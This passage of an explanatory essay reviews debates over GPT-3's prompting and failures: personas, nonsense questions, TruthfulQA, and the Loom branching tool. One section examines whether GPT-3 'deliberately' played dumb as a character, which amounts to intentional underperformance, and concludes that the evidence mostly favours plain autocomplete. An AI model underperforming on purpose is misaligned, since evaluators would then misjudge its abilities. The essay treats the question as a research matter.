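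In OpenAI's tests, larger models gained more from examples, which OpenAI's paper discussed as "meta-learning", or learning to learn. But janus found that larger models also gained more from a prompt with no examples. For them, a task description alone closed a larger share of the gap between the score with a control prompt, which did not specify the task, and the score with a few examples. Nostalgebraist compared calling the models "few-shot learners" to praising a friend's sharp hearing because she always hears things the second time.

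Some tasks do need examples. A user could invent a language called Roish by adding "ro" to the end of every English word, so that "writing" becomes "writingro". The model can't work out the rule from the name, because nobody has written in Roish before, but one translated sentence is enough to show the pattern. Reynolds and McDonell recommended examples for tasks like this, where the user wants an unusual format or a rule that is easier to show than to describe.

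### Sorting lists as Python code

The same follow-up work included a result that seemed to support zero-shot prompts even more strongly. GPT-3 sorted lists of numbers more accurately when the prompt presented the task as Python code with no solved examples than when the prompt contained many solved examples. The mixture formula may explain why. When a web page shows a line of Python and its output, the output is usually right because a computer produced it, whereas a list that a person sorted by hand is more likely to contain a mistake.

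A later rerun, with 200 trials of each prompt, only partly confirmed this. It used davinci-002, a base model that OpenAI released in 2023 to replace GPT-3. On lists of five numbers, the model did very well with every prompt. On lists of ten, it got about 25% right with 32 solved examples and about 60% with none, whether or not the prompt was framed as Python. The examples therefore hurt accuracy, and the Python framing added nothing. With Mixtral 8x7B, a newer base model, there was no clear difference between the prompts.

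Code prompts did not consistently beat ordinary text in tests of three GPT models on tasks such as question answering and summarisation. The style of the code made a large difference on some tasks and none on others. The Python result may therefore depend more on the particular model and kind of list than on who the model took the writer to be.

### What an expert's voice cannot add

A prompt can make an expert more likely to be the writer, but the network still produces the expert's answers. In the chemistry example, suppose the question is so hard that the network's expert is right only 40% of the time, while the novice is still right 30% of the time. The phrase that favours experts then raises the overall chance of a right answer from 31% to about 35%. If the network never learned the relevant fact, the phrase will only make a wrong answer sound more authoritative.

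Reynolds and McDonell used a prompt that had GPT-3 choose its own expert. In the prompt's story, the narrator types a question into a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person most qualified to answer it, dead or alive, real or fictional. GPT-3 chose Elon Musk for the question of how to make sure that advanced AI does what people intend. For the question of why the sky is blue, it chose the astronomer Carl Sagan and, writing as him, correctly explained that air scatters blue light more than red.

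GPT-3 did worse when asked for f(f(3)), where f(x) = x × x. The correct answer is 81. GPT-3's text gave the question to the mathematician John von Neumann, which seems a good choice, but he only stared at the narrator in silence, even when the narrator repeated it. The algebra problem had become a scene in a story, where a character can decline to answer. A more direct prompt, which proposed solving the problem in steps, produced the wrong answer, 27. Neither attempt shows whether another prompt would have worked.

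Other effects of prompts have little to do with who is writing. Gwern found that GPT-3's arithmetic improved greatly when large numbers had commas in them. The commas change how the program splits a number into tokens, which probably matters more than any hint about the writer. The order of examples in a few-shot prompt can also matter. On some classification tasks, the same examples could give good results in one order and accuracy close to chance in another, and an order that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. This would be hard to explain by saying that the prompt suggested a more competent author.

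It is easy to invent a story about the writer after a prompt has worked. nostalgebraist raised a related worry, that someone who keeps rewording a prompt contributes a lot of their own knowledge of language, so the test measures the person and the model together. A prompt that works on every version of a task is better evidence than one that worked once.

### Expert personas in tuned models

"You are an expert" became a common way to begin a prompt, and many people now use it with tuned models. It probably helps those models less, because they should already answer well without it, whereas a base model has to allow for the possibility that a novice is writing. The phrase is also weak evidence of expertise, since chemists rarely begin an answer by saying they are experts.

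*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) tested expert-persona prompts on two benchmarks. On one, MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the personas lowered accuracy in all four subject groups. Longer personas lowered it more, but even the shortest reduced the overall score to 68.0%.

Results on MT-Bench, in which another model marks written answers out of ten, were more mixed. Long expert personas raised scores in five of eight categories, including writing and role-play. The largest gains were 0.65 points for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for science and engineering questions. Scores fell by 0.65 for coding, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics.

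The paper's explanation is that models learn facts and basic reasoning during their original training and can use them without special instructions, so the extra instructions in a persona can interfere. This explanation fits the losses on MMLU, where the form of the answer hardly matters, but fits the gain in science and engineering less well. How the answer is written may matter more there, because the marks are for the written explanation as well as the facts in it.

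The leading models also score far above 68% on MMLU, so the effect may differ in stronger models. Even among the tested models, the effect varied with the model, the task and where the persona appeared in the prompt.

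## Whether GPT-3's mistakes belong to the model or to the character

When GPT-3 made a mistake in 2020, critics usually concluded that it lacked the knowledge to do better. Some heavy users replied that the mistake belonged to the character GPT-3 was writing. If that character is a confused student, the next line should be confused, and a good model of text will write it that way.

The argument behind this answer can be set out in four steps:

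1. Training rewards GPT-3 for continuing text plausibly, whether or not the continuation is correct.
2. For many prompts, the most plausible writer of the next lines is ignorant, joking or wrong.
3. A wrong answer may therefore show what that writer would say, and not the best answer the network can produce.
4. So a failed prompt does not prove that GPT-3 lacks the ability.

The first step follows from the log loss, and the second is easy to check by reading the web. The third is qualified by "may", so it has to be argued case by case. The conclusion is modest, but people often used it to suggest the stronger claim that GPT-3 probably did have the ability. That doesn't follow, because a network that never learned the ability will also fail.

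Gwern concluded, "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA*, a MetaFilter discussion, quoted the tweet on 18 July 2020. Gwern added that when GPT-3 failed, some other prompt and settings nearly always worked.

The maxim is right that failures can't prove a model lacks an ability, but they can still be evidence that it does. Suppose a model with the ability shows it on 40% of reasonable prompts, while a model without it gets the answer by luck 5% of the time. If the two cases start out equally likely, the chance that the model has the ability falls to 39% after one failure, 9% after failures on five different prompts, and 1% after ten. This assumes the prompts fail independently, so failures on ten small rewordings of one bad prompt would be much weaker evidence.

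Benchmarks have the same problem, because their scores usually come from a single prompt format. A low score may partly reflect outputs that were not attempts at the task, as in the translation tests that nostalgebraist discussed.

### Nonsense questions

GPT-3's best-known mistakes appear in Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020). Lacker, a software engineer with early access to the API, used OpenAI's default question-and-answer prompt, which consisted of five trivia questions with correct answers in full sentences. GPT-3 did well on ordinary questions, such as how many eyes a giraffe has, but it also answered that the sun has one eye, that there are three bonks in a quoit, and that Queen Elizabeth I was president of the United States in 1600. When Lacker asked whether it understood these questions, it answered that it did.

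All five questions in the prompt Lacker used were sensible, and each was followed by a confident answer, so the most likely continuation was another confident answer. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 was not quite able to object to a nonsensical question or admit ignorance, but also pointed out that other prompts could change its behaviour drastically. People who shared the examples often left out that caveat.

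Nick Cammarata, who worked at OpenAI, replied on Twitter that GPT-3 was "not trying to be right" but completing what it thought the AI in the text would do. He added an introduction describing a conversation with a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples of nonsense questions. GPT-3 then rejected some of the questions it had answered for Lacker.

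Cammarata had not tried many prompts and thought the result might be luck, so Arram Sabeti ran a larger test in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense* (2020), with more examples and a temperature of zero. GPT-3 accepted 29 of 36 sensible questions and rejected 14 of 15 nonsense questions. It failed to reject a question about the volume of a square, which people also get wrong.

The API showed how close some of these choices between answers were. In a trial with Cammarata's prompt, GPT-3 gave "yo" a probability of 36% as the first token after the question about bonks. The second most likely token, at 17.5%, was "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks." At a temperature of zero, the user sees only the answer that begins with "yo".

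GPT-3's mistakes in Sabeti's test are at least as informative as the totals. GPT-3 first rejected a question about how a computer hard drive works. Sabeti noticed that both examples in the prompt beginning with "How" were nonsense, so he added two sensible ones and got a correct answer. The total includes this answer as a success. He also rewrote the nonsense examples as similar but sensible questions, and GPT-3 rejected six of these eight, including "Why does Hawaii have so many rainbows?" The total excludes these questions, along with five ordinary ones that GPT-3 got right. GPT-3 also replied "yo be real" to half of the sensible but unanswerable questions, such as what Cleopatra had for breakfast on a certain day.

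Nonsense questions came up again in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter used some as evidence of GPT-3's emptiness. In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* (2022), a LessWrong user called rictic answered with a version of Cammarata's prompt. Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, was not convinced. He suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from odd ones, and would reject a meaningful question if it was odd enough. The examples of Sabeti's rainbows and Cleopatra's breakfast fit this suspicion quite well.

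Even so, Lacker's original claim was too strong. GPT-3 could reject questions if the text gave it a reason to, and it usually rejected the right ones. But it may have picked up a rough rule from the examples in the new prompt, so the result didn't show that it already had a clear idea of nonsense that the first character had masked.

### John and the parentheses

In July 2020 an AI Dungeon player, Arthur Breitman, tried and failed to teach a character called John to recognise balanced parentheses, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested on Twitter that GPT-3 might not understand the task, or might have predicted that *John* would not learn it. He offered OpenAI $1,000 if it could say definitively whether GPT-3 had "deliberately" underperformed in that session, and expected nobody to claim the money.

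Much of the discussion took place in a LessWrong thread, *$1000 bounty for OpenAI to show whether GPT3 was "deliberately" pretending to be stupider than it is* (2020). Several commenters found the question odd because GPT-3 had learned to imitate text, so it would write something stupid where the text called for it. One compared this to asking a system for a cartoon and getting one, even though it could have made a realistic picture.

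However, "deliberately" could mean two things. The network might work out the right answer and then write a wrong one because John would get it wrong. Or it might never work out the right answer in John's story, although it would in a textbook. Both could produce the same text. In one session discussed in the thread, the wolf character Holo is asked for 8 + 2 + 8 + 1 + 1 and hopefully suggests 19. She then looks at the screen, sees the correct answer, 20, and says she has lost again. The network may have worked out 20 before writing 19, or it may equally have produced 19 by a poor calculation and 20 by a better one a few tokens later.

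A similar thing happened when a user gave GPT-3 some common-sense questions through AI Dungeon, with Stephen Hawking as the character. The prompt described Hawking as very smart and said he answered clearly and correctly. Hawking said that three plates with one cookie each held eight cookies. GPT-3 then wrote the player's next line, which politely corrected him and said the answer was three. Because GPT-3 wrote both the mistake and the correction, the exchange is good evidence that the mistake was not all it could do. It does little to support the idea that GPT-3 was portraying Hawking as stupid, since the prompt had asked for the opposite.

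One commenter in the thread tried to find a character who could handle balanced parentheses. Mathematicians didn't help, and neither did offering a character $1,000 to learn. The commenter then added a calculator that displayed "BALANCED" or "UNBALANCED", and a computer running Python, on the theory that a machine has no reason to pretend to be incapable. The calculator judged (A−B)² to be unbalanced. In another attempt, a mathematician wrote out examples of balanced parentheses, and the text turned into an endless row of opening brackets. The commenter concluded that autocomplete explained these results better than role-playing did.

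These tests are evidence against the idea that John's personality was the main obstacle. They do not settle what GPT-3 itself could do, because AI Dungeon used a version fine-tuned on adventure stories, where a calculator might plausibly be broken and give wrong answers. Another participant proposed a better test, which would use the API to compare the probability of the correct answer after a prompt about a smart person and after one about a dumb person, on increasingly difficult problems. A difference would show that the character mattered, but not whether the network had worked out the right answer while writing the dumb person's lines.

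For GPT-3 to play dumb in the stronger sense, it would also have to keep track of what a character doesn't know. A participant tested this with a story in which Bob, who knows no French, pretends to read a French book and a friend asks him for a summary. About 20 to 30% of the continuations made sense, including one in which Bob says nothing because he has no idea what the book says. In most of the others, GPT-3 lost track of the situation, so it probably wasn't carefully keeping track of John's ignorance of parentheses either.

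"Simulators" later quoted an anecdote of the same type. As Alexander retold it in *Janus' Simulators*, a user asked GPT a question and got a dumb answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer the question and got a smart one. Alexander's explanation was that GPT had first been trying only to complete a text about the question, not to answer it. The story illustrates the argument but adds little support for it, because the user already knew that the first answer was bad, and a second answer to the original prompt might also have been better.

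### Marcus and Davis's test cases

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that GPT-2 had no idea what it was talking about, and listed simple prompts that it completed absurdly. Gwern reran the prompts on GPT-3 that summer, and it handled them much better. Marcus and Davis then wrote new prompts and concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) that GPT-3 had no idea what it was talking about either.

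OpenAI had refused Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so the researcher Douglas Summers-Stay ran their prompts. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), their full record, lists 157 tests, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. They called these numbers "essentially meaningless", because they had written the questions to be difficult and had dropped any that AI Dungeon answered sensibly. The filter was also flawed if AI Dungeon's safeguard was in place, because some of the replies they used to choose questions for GPT-3 would then have come from GPT-2.

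In the most famous case, the prompt describes "you" pouring some cranberry juice and absentmindedly adding a teaspoon of grape juice. The mixture looks OK, you have a bad cold and can't smell anything, and you are very thirsty, so you drink it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis took this as a sign that GPT-3 thought grape juice was poisonous, and noted that shops sell cranberry-grape juice.

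A reader of a story containing this passage would probably expect something bad too, because writers don't usually mention that a character can't smell a drink unless the smell matters. Gwern similarly warned that GPT-3 treats irrelevant details in any prompt as relevant, because the details in human writing generally are. On this view, the grape juice answer reflects the conventions of mystery stories, and a fair test would ask directly whether the mixture is safe.

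Some of the other failures are harder to excuse in this way. In one test, your mother was in Barcelona and your father in Tokyo when you were born, and GPT-3 continued that you were born in Tokyo. No common type of story calls for this mistake. But it came from the run with random sampling, and at a temperature of zero GPT-3 correctly chose Barcelona. In another test, a dining table is wider than the doorway. GPT-3, at a temperature of zero, had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. Neither random sampling nor an ignorant narrator convincingly explains that answer.

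In June 2022 Scott Alexander tried six of the published failures on the then-current version of GPT-3. It got four right and one wrong, with one doubtful. In *My Bet* (2022), he described a cycle in which critics find something a model can't do, a bigger model does it, and the critics move on to something slightly harder. He did not claim that the 2020 model could already have answered correctly. His account offers a third explanation for the failures, that GPT-3 may have lacked the ability and only needed to be larger or better trained.

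Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that a person who retests only failures can find improvement but never decline. Chance makes this worse, because a model with an even chance on every question would turn about half of its failures into successes on a second try, and would get at least four out of six right about a third of the time.

They reran 80 examples and found that the newer model wandered off the subject less and gave fewer bizarre answers. By their strict marking, though, the success rate had risen only from 45% to 50%, and some answers had got worse. In one example, six frogs were on a log, then two left and three joined. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly said that there were now seven, but in 2022 it said five.

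The 2022 model, text-davinci-002, had also been tuned to follow instructions, so neither rerun shows how the original model would have done with a better prompt. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022), on a statistics blog, accused OpenAI of employing 40 people to clean up GPT-3's answers by hand. OpenAI's contractors did write and rank example answers for training, but this is far from proof that they patched published mistakes one by one. Because of that training, a question that GPT-3 failed in 2020 and passed in 2022 is weak evidence about the base model.

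### Common misconceptions

If GPT-3 gives false answers because people do, a better imitator should repeat popular falsehoods more often. This prediction is easier to test than any single anecdote. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and superstition. They called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it was likely in the text the model had learned from. They counted GPT-3's answer of 14812 for 1241 × 123 (the correct answer is 152,643) as a different sort of error, a failure to learn multiplication.

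TruthfulQA uses a question about smashing a mirror to show that a larger model can be less truthful. The smallest GPT-3 model tested, with 350 million parameters, answered only "You smash a mirror." The 6.7-billion-parameter model answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces. The full GPT-3 answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Larger models were generally less truthful in every family tested. The largest GPT-Neo/J model, from a series of open imitations of GPT-3, was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. The full GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It was truthful 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access.

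Part of this gap between large and small models comes from the scoring. Lin and colleagues counted an answer as truthful if it said nothing false, so "No comment" passed, and so did the smallest model's useless remark about the mirror. Larger models said more and had more chances to be wrong. But they also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they could not avoid the question.

The choice of questions is a more serious concern. The researchers arrived at 437 of them by removing any that the full GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, which biases the test against that model. They wrote the other 380 without this filter. The filter can't easily explain why other model families showed the same trend. Larger models also did better on questions with the same wording that didn't involve a misconception. Imitation is therefore a good explanation for at least much of the result.

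TruthfulQA supports the first two steps of the argument more than it supports the claim of hidden knowledge. If GPT-3 knew the truth and was writing as a superstitious person, a prompt that called for truthful answers should have produced more answers that were both true and informative. Lin and colleagues found that the prompt significantly affected how often GPT-3's answers were true, but not how often they were both true and informative. Even with the best prompt, 21% of its answers were both, against 87% of the human participant's. The prompt mainly made GPT-3 more likely to avoid answering. Another prompt might have revealed more knowledge, but the researchers deliberately did not tune their prompts on the test questions.

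### Whether anything could count as a failure

The main weakness of this approach is that a defender can answer any failure with "perhaps another prompt". Gwern wrote that the question is "whether any prompt works", and there is always another prompt to try. No result can prove the defender wrong, because a success shows that GPT-3 has the ability and a failure can be explained by saying it was writing as someone who doesn't.

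The standard is also too easy to meet. A prompt that contains the answer will work, and so will a series of hints from a user. Even an honest search for prompts can mislead. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on the same four yes-or-no questions, and GPT-3 guesses at random each time. There is a 48% chance that GPT-3 will get all four right with at least one prompt (1 − (15/16)¹⁰). The tester may then report that GPT-3 can do the task with the right prompt.

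The solution is to choose the prompt first and then test it on new questions. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* suggested doing this for the parentheses. Somebody would write down an exact method, including when to stop, and several people would try it independently and measure its accuracy. Another commenter wanted people to study the wrong answers more closely. For example, GPT-3 might have memorised sums of short numbers, and the pattern of its mistakes on longer ones could help show whether it had.

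Defenders of GPT-3 fairly complained that critics often tried one prompt, found a failure and announced that language models could never do the task. A commenter in the same discussion estimated that choosing the best outputs might make good samples look a hundred times more common than they are, while bad prompts and settings could make them billions of times rarer. An effect as large as the second figure is possible, because a temperature of zero can hide a correct answer completely.

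In practice, Gwern accepted some failures as real. Before blaming the model, Gwern checked for four common causes: a short context window, a bad prompt, unlucky sampling, and the way GPT-3 splits text into tokens. The last is a limit of the model that no choice of character can remove.

### Limits that a character could not explain

Because GPT-3 reads tokens, it gets no direct information about a word's letters or sound. Two words that rhyme may have nothing in common in the network's input. GPT-3 could explain what a rhyme was and write good parodies, but its poems seldom rhymed. Gwern attributed this to tokens and predicted that no clever prompt would make GPT-3 rhyme fluently. Many API users tried to prove this wrong and failed.

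A single good prompt could have refuted this claim, which answers part of the charge that nothing could count as a failure. The claim also had some support, since GPT-3 got better at anagrams when users put spaces between the letters so that each letter became its own token. Gwern also expected larger models to improve only slowly at rhyming, which was too pessimistic. Later models rhyme quite easily, even though they still read tokens.

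GPT-3 also does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it may be able to describe a procedure but not carry it out in one go. When Lacker asked it for a line of Ruby code that reverses a list, it wrote a correct one. When he asked it to reverse a list of eight numbers, it put them in the wrong order.

Gwern found an even clearer case in parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. Gwern looked at the probabilities of the answers instead of sampling them, and they stayed almost exactly at 50:50 however many solved examples the prompt contained. This is much better evidence of a missing ability than a list of wrong answers, because sampling can produce a wrong answer even when the correct one is more probable. The evidence applies only to answering immediately, since GPT-3 could work out parity if the prompt made it write down each step.

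AI Dungeon's patient characters wrote out their working, which gave the network more computation to use in reaching an answer. Changing the character can therefore add to what the network is able to do, as well as reveal what it could already do. If a tutor character succeeds where a bare question failed, that doesn't prove the answer was available all along.

nostalgebraist accepted that prompts could hide abilities, but in *larger language models may disappoint you* still doubted that size alone would remove every weakness. In the event, most of the 2020 failures did not last. Later models can compare the weights of a toaster and a pencil, match parentheses of ordinary length, and do the sums that defeated Holo. According to a commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, the models behind ChatGPT and Bing already got Hofstadter's examples right, though they still often made things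 up. Developers had by then changed the size of the models, their training and the way people prompted them, so these successes mostly show that the failures were not permanent limits of language models. They don't show that GPT-3 could have avoided them.

### Abilities in later base models

A fairer test of hidden ability keeps the network the same and changes only how it produces text. Karan and Du did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), using newer base models. Their method favours answers whose full text has a high probability under the model. It needs no further training and no person or program to pick out the right answers.

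This differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a model starts its answer with one approach 60% of the time, and that approach leads to ten equally likely answers. The other 40% of the time, it starts with a second approach that always leads to the same answer. Squaring the probability of each complete answer and rescaling raises the second approach to about 82%. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probability of each token instead, which lowers the second approach to about 31%.

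One of the base models did nearly as well on mathematics problems as a version of itself tuned on such problems by reinforcement learning. It did better than the tuned version on programming problems, which the tuning had not covered. The base model evidently could solve many problems that it failed under ordinary sampling, as one would expect from Gwern's maxim. The procedure chose the answers by the model's own probabilities, so the experimenters could not have supplied them by retrying until they saw something they liked.

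The method needs much more computation than ordinary sampling, and it can only find answers to which the model already gives some probability. It also relies on correct answers being more probable than wrong ones. That may often be true for a mathematical proof, where mistakes vary widely, but it is not true for the smashed mirror. If a model gives most of its probability to seven years of bad luck, the method will make it give that answer even more often.

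## Loom and the idea that a language model generates a multiverse

People who argued over GPT-3's mistakes often relied on only one or two continuations of a prompt, and AI Dungeon made it awkward to collect more. janus spent hundreds of hours with GPT-3, first through AI Dungeon and later through the API, according to the *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation*, which a former housemate wrote for a collection of janus's work. This led to Loom, a program that keeps every continuation of a text and arranges them as a tree. In the January 2021 blog post "Language models are multiverse generators", janus argued that a model's real product is the whole tree of possible texts.

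### How Loom works

AI Dungeon players who wanted to keep more than one version of a story had to duplicate the whole adventure. In a post quoted in *Multiverse Writing*, janus complained that nothing showed the copies had forked from the same point. After a few forks, the player had a confusing collection of adventures.

Gwern also wanted branches, but for readers. *Choose-Your-Own-Adventure AI Dungeon Games* proposes that players pick from listed options, as in the children's books, and that the model write a new page only when a player reaches the end of a branch. Loom was for writers, who might want to see the alternatives side by side.

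Each node of a Loom tree holds a piece of text. If the user types "The captain opened the" and asks for five continuations, the program samples GPT-3 five times from the same prompt and attaches each result as a child of that node. The user can continue any of them or start again from an earlier point in the tree. The command list published with the code in socketteer's *loom* includes a command that saves an edited passage as a new sibling and leaves the original in place. Another command lets the user select one word of a finished passage and step through the other tokens the model might have put there.

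The program has two main views. The reading view shows one node and everything above it as continuous prose. The tree view shows the nodes as linked boxes, which the user can collapse, move or split.

A third display, opened with a button labelled "Wavefunction", shows the probabilities of the next few tokens before the user has chosen any of them. It draws each possible token as a block sized by its probability. In the earlier example, "door" would get 50% of the first column, "letter" 30% and "hatch" 20%. If a full stop follows "door" 40% of the time and "and" follows it 20%, their blocks take up 20% and 10% of the second column, because each probability is multiplied by the 50% for "door". When the user clicks on "door", the display zooms in and those two blocks grow to 40% and 20%.

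Branching at regular intervals wastes effort, because at many points only one token makes sense. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Multiversal views on language models*, described a method that adds different tokens at a branching point until their combined probability passes a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the captain's sentence would split three ways. If the model gave one token a probability above 99%, the text would continue without branching. The resulting tree shows where the story could have gone differently, according to the model's probabilities.

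### One present and many futures

Reynolds and McDonell's paper, which appeared in February 2021, presented the multiverse idea to researchers who design software interfaces. Its central claim follows from the generation loop. A text so far has many possible futures, and the model gives each one a weight, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | prompt) = Π P(xₜ | prompt, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

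Sampling picks one of these futures. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ continuations just ten tokens long, though nearly all are gibberish with almost no probability.

The word "multiverse" comes from quantum mechanics, which gives probabilities for the possible results of a measurement. On the older view, all but one of these possibilities disappear when the measurement is made. On the many-worlds view, which goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett, every result happens in its own branch of the universe, and an observer in one branch sees only the result there. In the comparison with a language model, the text so far is the present state of the world, the network is the law that governs how that state develops, and drawing a token is a measurement.

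The comparison also gives a way to measure the information that sampling adds to a text. An event with probability p carries −log₂ p bits of information, so drawing "door" adds one bit and drawing "hatch" adds 2.3. Neither the prompt nor the network determines which word appears. janus took a similar idea from *Language Ex Machina*, an essay written largely by a GPT model. According to the essay, physical laws alone would leave the universe a "perfect latticework prison", and each measurement supplies something the laws do not determine.

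Reynolds and McDonell described a second kind of uncertainty, about the present. A passage of prose leaves most of its world undescribed. If a story has introduced a mysterious mentor without revealing whether he is good or evil, the model may continue it either way, and the two continuations imply different things about what he was already like in chapter one. They called this "interpretational multiplicity" and used "dynamic multiplicity" for the different futures that follow from the same present.

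### Where the comparison with physics fails

Physical branches that split from one moment share their whole past, but branches of a story share only the text written before the split. Two continuations of the same sentence may therefore give a captain different pasts, with a daughter in one and no children in the other.

The many-worlds view also holds that all the branches exist, but GPT-3 computes only the ones that somebody samples. If the sampled word is "door", then "hatch" had only a probability, and there is no story about what lay under the hatch. Loom can make that story seem to exist already, because the user can always go back and generate it.

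Quantum mechanics also differs from a language model in how it combines the routes to an outcome. A language model adds their probabilities, so two routes at 25% each always make 50%. Quantum mechanics assigns each route an amplitude, which can be negative or complex, then adds the amplitudes and squares the size of the total to get a probability. Two routes with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5 therefore cancel out, and the outcome never happens. This cancelling produces interference patterns in light, which janus studied as an amateur before taking up GPT-3.

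Text generation also loses information about the past, because the oldest tokens drop out of a full context window. *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* treats this step as part of what GPT does. If two stories have different openings but the same last 2,048 tokens, GPT-3 therefore assigns the same probabilities to their possible continuations. The basic equations of quantum mechanics don't lose information about the past in this way.

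Finally, a Loom user works from outside the tree and can compare two branches, copy a sentence from one to the other, or give a node two parents so that separate plots arrive at the same scene. Nobody inside a physical branch can do that. The comparison with many-worlds is best taken as a picture of weighted branching, which is useful whether or not the many-worlds view is true.

### Who wrote the chosen branch

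Suppose a Loom user generates five continuations of about 50 words each, picks one, and repeats this three more times. Continuing every branch the same way would give 5⁴ = 625 possible endings, but the user reads only 20 continuations because the program never generates the branches below the rejected ones. Each choice of one in five carries log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information, so the four choices carry about 9.3 bits.

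If the model's uncertainty at each word is about equal to a choice among 20 equally likely words, each word carries about 4.3 bits and the 200-word story carries about 860. By this estimate, the user supplied about 1% of the story's information without typing anything after the prompt.

The effect of the same 9.3 bits looks much larger when measured by the story's quality. This selection can make a given ending up to 625 times as likely as in a single run. If one continuation in ten is good, whatever came before, a single run will be good at all four steps once in 10,000 tries. With five continuations to choose from, the chance of at least one good one is 41% at each step and 2.8% at all four, about 280 times the chance in a single run. A user who keeps generating at each step until a good continuation appears will succeed every time, after reading about 40 continuations on average. A reader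 who sees only the result may think the model usually writes this well.

It is hard to say who wrote the text, because the network supplied the probabilities, a random number generator made most of the choices, and the user made a few important ones. Editing complicates this further, because typing one word that the model gave a one in 1,000 chance adds about ten bits of information, more than all four choices together.

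Five testers used Reynolds and McDonell's interface, Loom, to write thousands of pages of stories, and three reported a new sense of creative freedom. But when the program made text easy to generate and hard to change, people tended to passively choose from its output, and a badly designed interface could weaken their sense that the work was theirs. The testers also found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories consistent, despite the short context window. This was partly their own doing, since they could discard any branch that contradicted the plot. With five users and no comparison group, the results are weak evidence of how much Loom helped.

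"Language Ex Machina" is an example of this mixed authorship. The essay credits its text to code-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's base models, with curation on Loom and small human edits. janus wrote that generating the essay's many branches helped form ideas that became central to the writing on simulators. Counting who chose which words would therefore miss the model's influence on those ideas.

A tree can record how a story was written, which the finished story doesn't show. *First Cloth* (2026) shows a recent tree with four nodes, each labelled with its writer. A person wrote the opening, in which a human and a machine sit at a loom. GPT-4's base model wrote two continuations, and Anthropic's Claude wrote an ending. The record also gives the probability of the base model's most likely next word, "working", as about 15%.

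### What branching showed about the model

When GPT-3 generates 20 continuations of one prompt, the characters often contradict one another from one continuation to the next. A mentor may be loyal in some and a traitor in others, and explain his reasons convincingly in both. The model has a distribution over possible continuations, and each continuation is one sample from it, so it would be odd to take either speech as GPT-3's own opinion of the mentor. For the same reason, an answer in which a character claims to love or hate humanity is poor evidence of what the model "thinks".

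Outputs are still evidence about the model and the prompt together, as when 19 of 20 continuations make the mentor a traitor. If none of the 20 does, the true rate could still easily be 10%, and a user would need about 300 continuations without a traitor to be reasonably confident that it was below 1%. The sample also has to be fair. All the children of a single node make a fair sample, but a whole Loom tree does not, because people mostly extend the branches they like.

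How much the branches differ also depends on training. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* compared an older GPT-3 with the version tuned on human feedback by asking each for a random number. The older model's answers varied, and so did its failures to give a number. At the same temperature, the tuned model almost always gave 63, and usually 66 when it didn't. Rewording the request changed its most common answer. A single answer from the tuned model is therefore a much better guide to its next answer, at least for that exact prompt, so the lesson about incompatible characters applies mainly to base models.

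### Characters who suspect that they are being written

Alexander's September 2022 post also described stories in which characters gradually work out that some kind of fiction engine is writing them. According to janus, this happened most often after GPT-3 made a mistake, such as putting a cell phone in a Victorian story.

The most elaborate example imitates a chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Professor Quirrell teaches Harry about "Dittomancy", the making of magical books that contain many possible stories at once, and describes spirits that are self-aware only on the page. A slide in the lecture starts typing itself, and Harry guesses that the page makes "a huge probability wave" and that a universe comes into being as he reads.

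This describes Loom fairly well, and it would be startling if GPT-3 had written it unaided. Alexander called it a "rigged demo". janus had spent a long time picking branches and then chosen a favourite story, and Alexander had quoted the best parts. janus had also built Loom and written about multiverses, so would have been quick to notice a branch that moved toward those subjects.

Loom makes it easy to find rare turns in a story, such as a character growing suspicious. Once the user keeps a branch with that turn, the model generates every later continuation from text that includes it.

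Some cases needed less help. GPT-3 sometimes got stuck repeating a sentence and then wrote that this was an example of text from a language model. Its training data included web pages about GPT-2, which often showed GPT-2 stuck in the same kind of loop. When janus tried to generate documentation for Loom, the text broke down into a column of "and"s, followed by the announcement of an essay on how to use GPT-2. The announcement named a language model, but it was GPT-2 rather than GPT-3. That mistake is to be expected if the model was recognising a familiar type of web page, and it gives no reason to think that the network was observing itself.

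### Whether a chess engine would be a multiverse generator too

One reader on LessWrong found the multiverse idea natural and even useful, but worried that it was persuasive mainly because people read so much into text. Chess and poker programs also face a choice at every step. Stockfish, a leading chess engine, scores the available moves, and a standard formula called softmax turns scores into probabilities:

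pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Three moves with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 would get probabilities of about 51%, 31% and 19%. Repeating this for every position produces an enormous weighted tree, much like the one in Loom, and few people would call it profound. Unlike in Loom, different sequences of moves can lead to the same chess position, but this matters little to the comparison.

The objection is mathematically correct. GPT-3 also gets its probabilities by applying softmax to a list of scores, and branching by itself is easy to produce.

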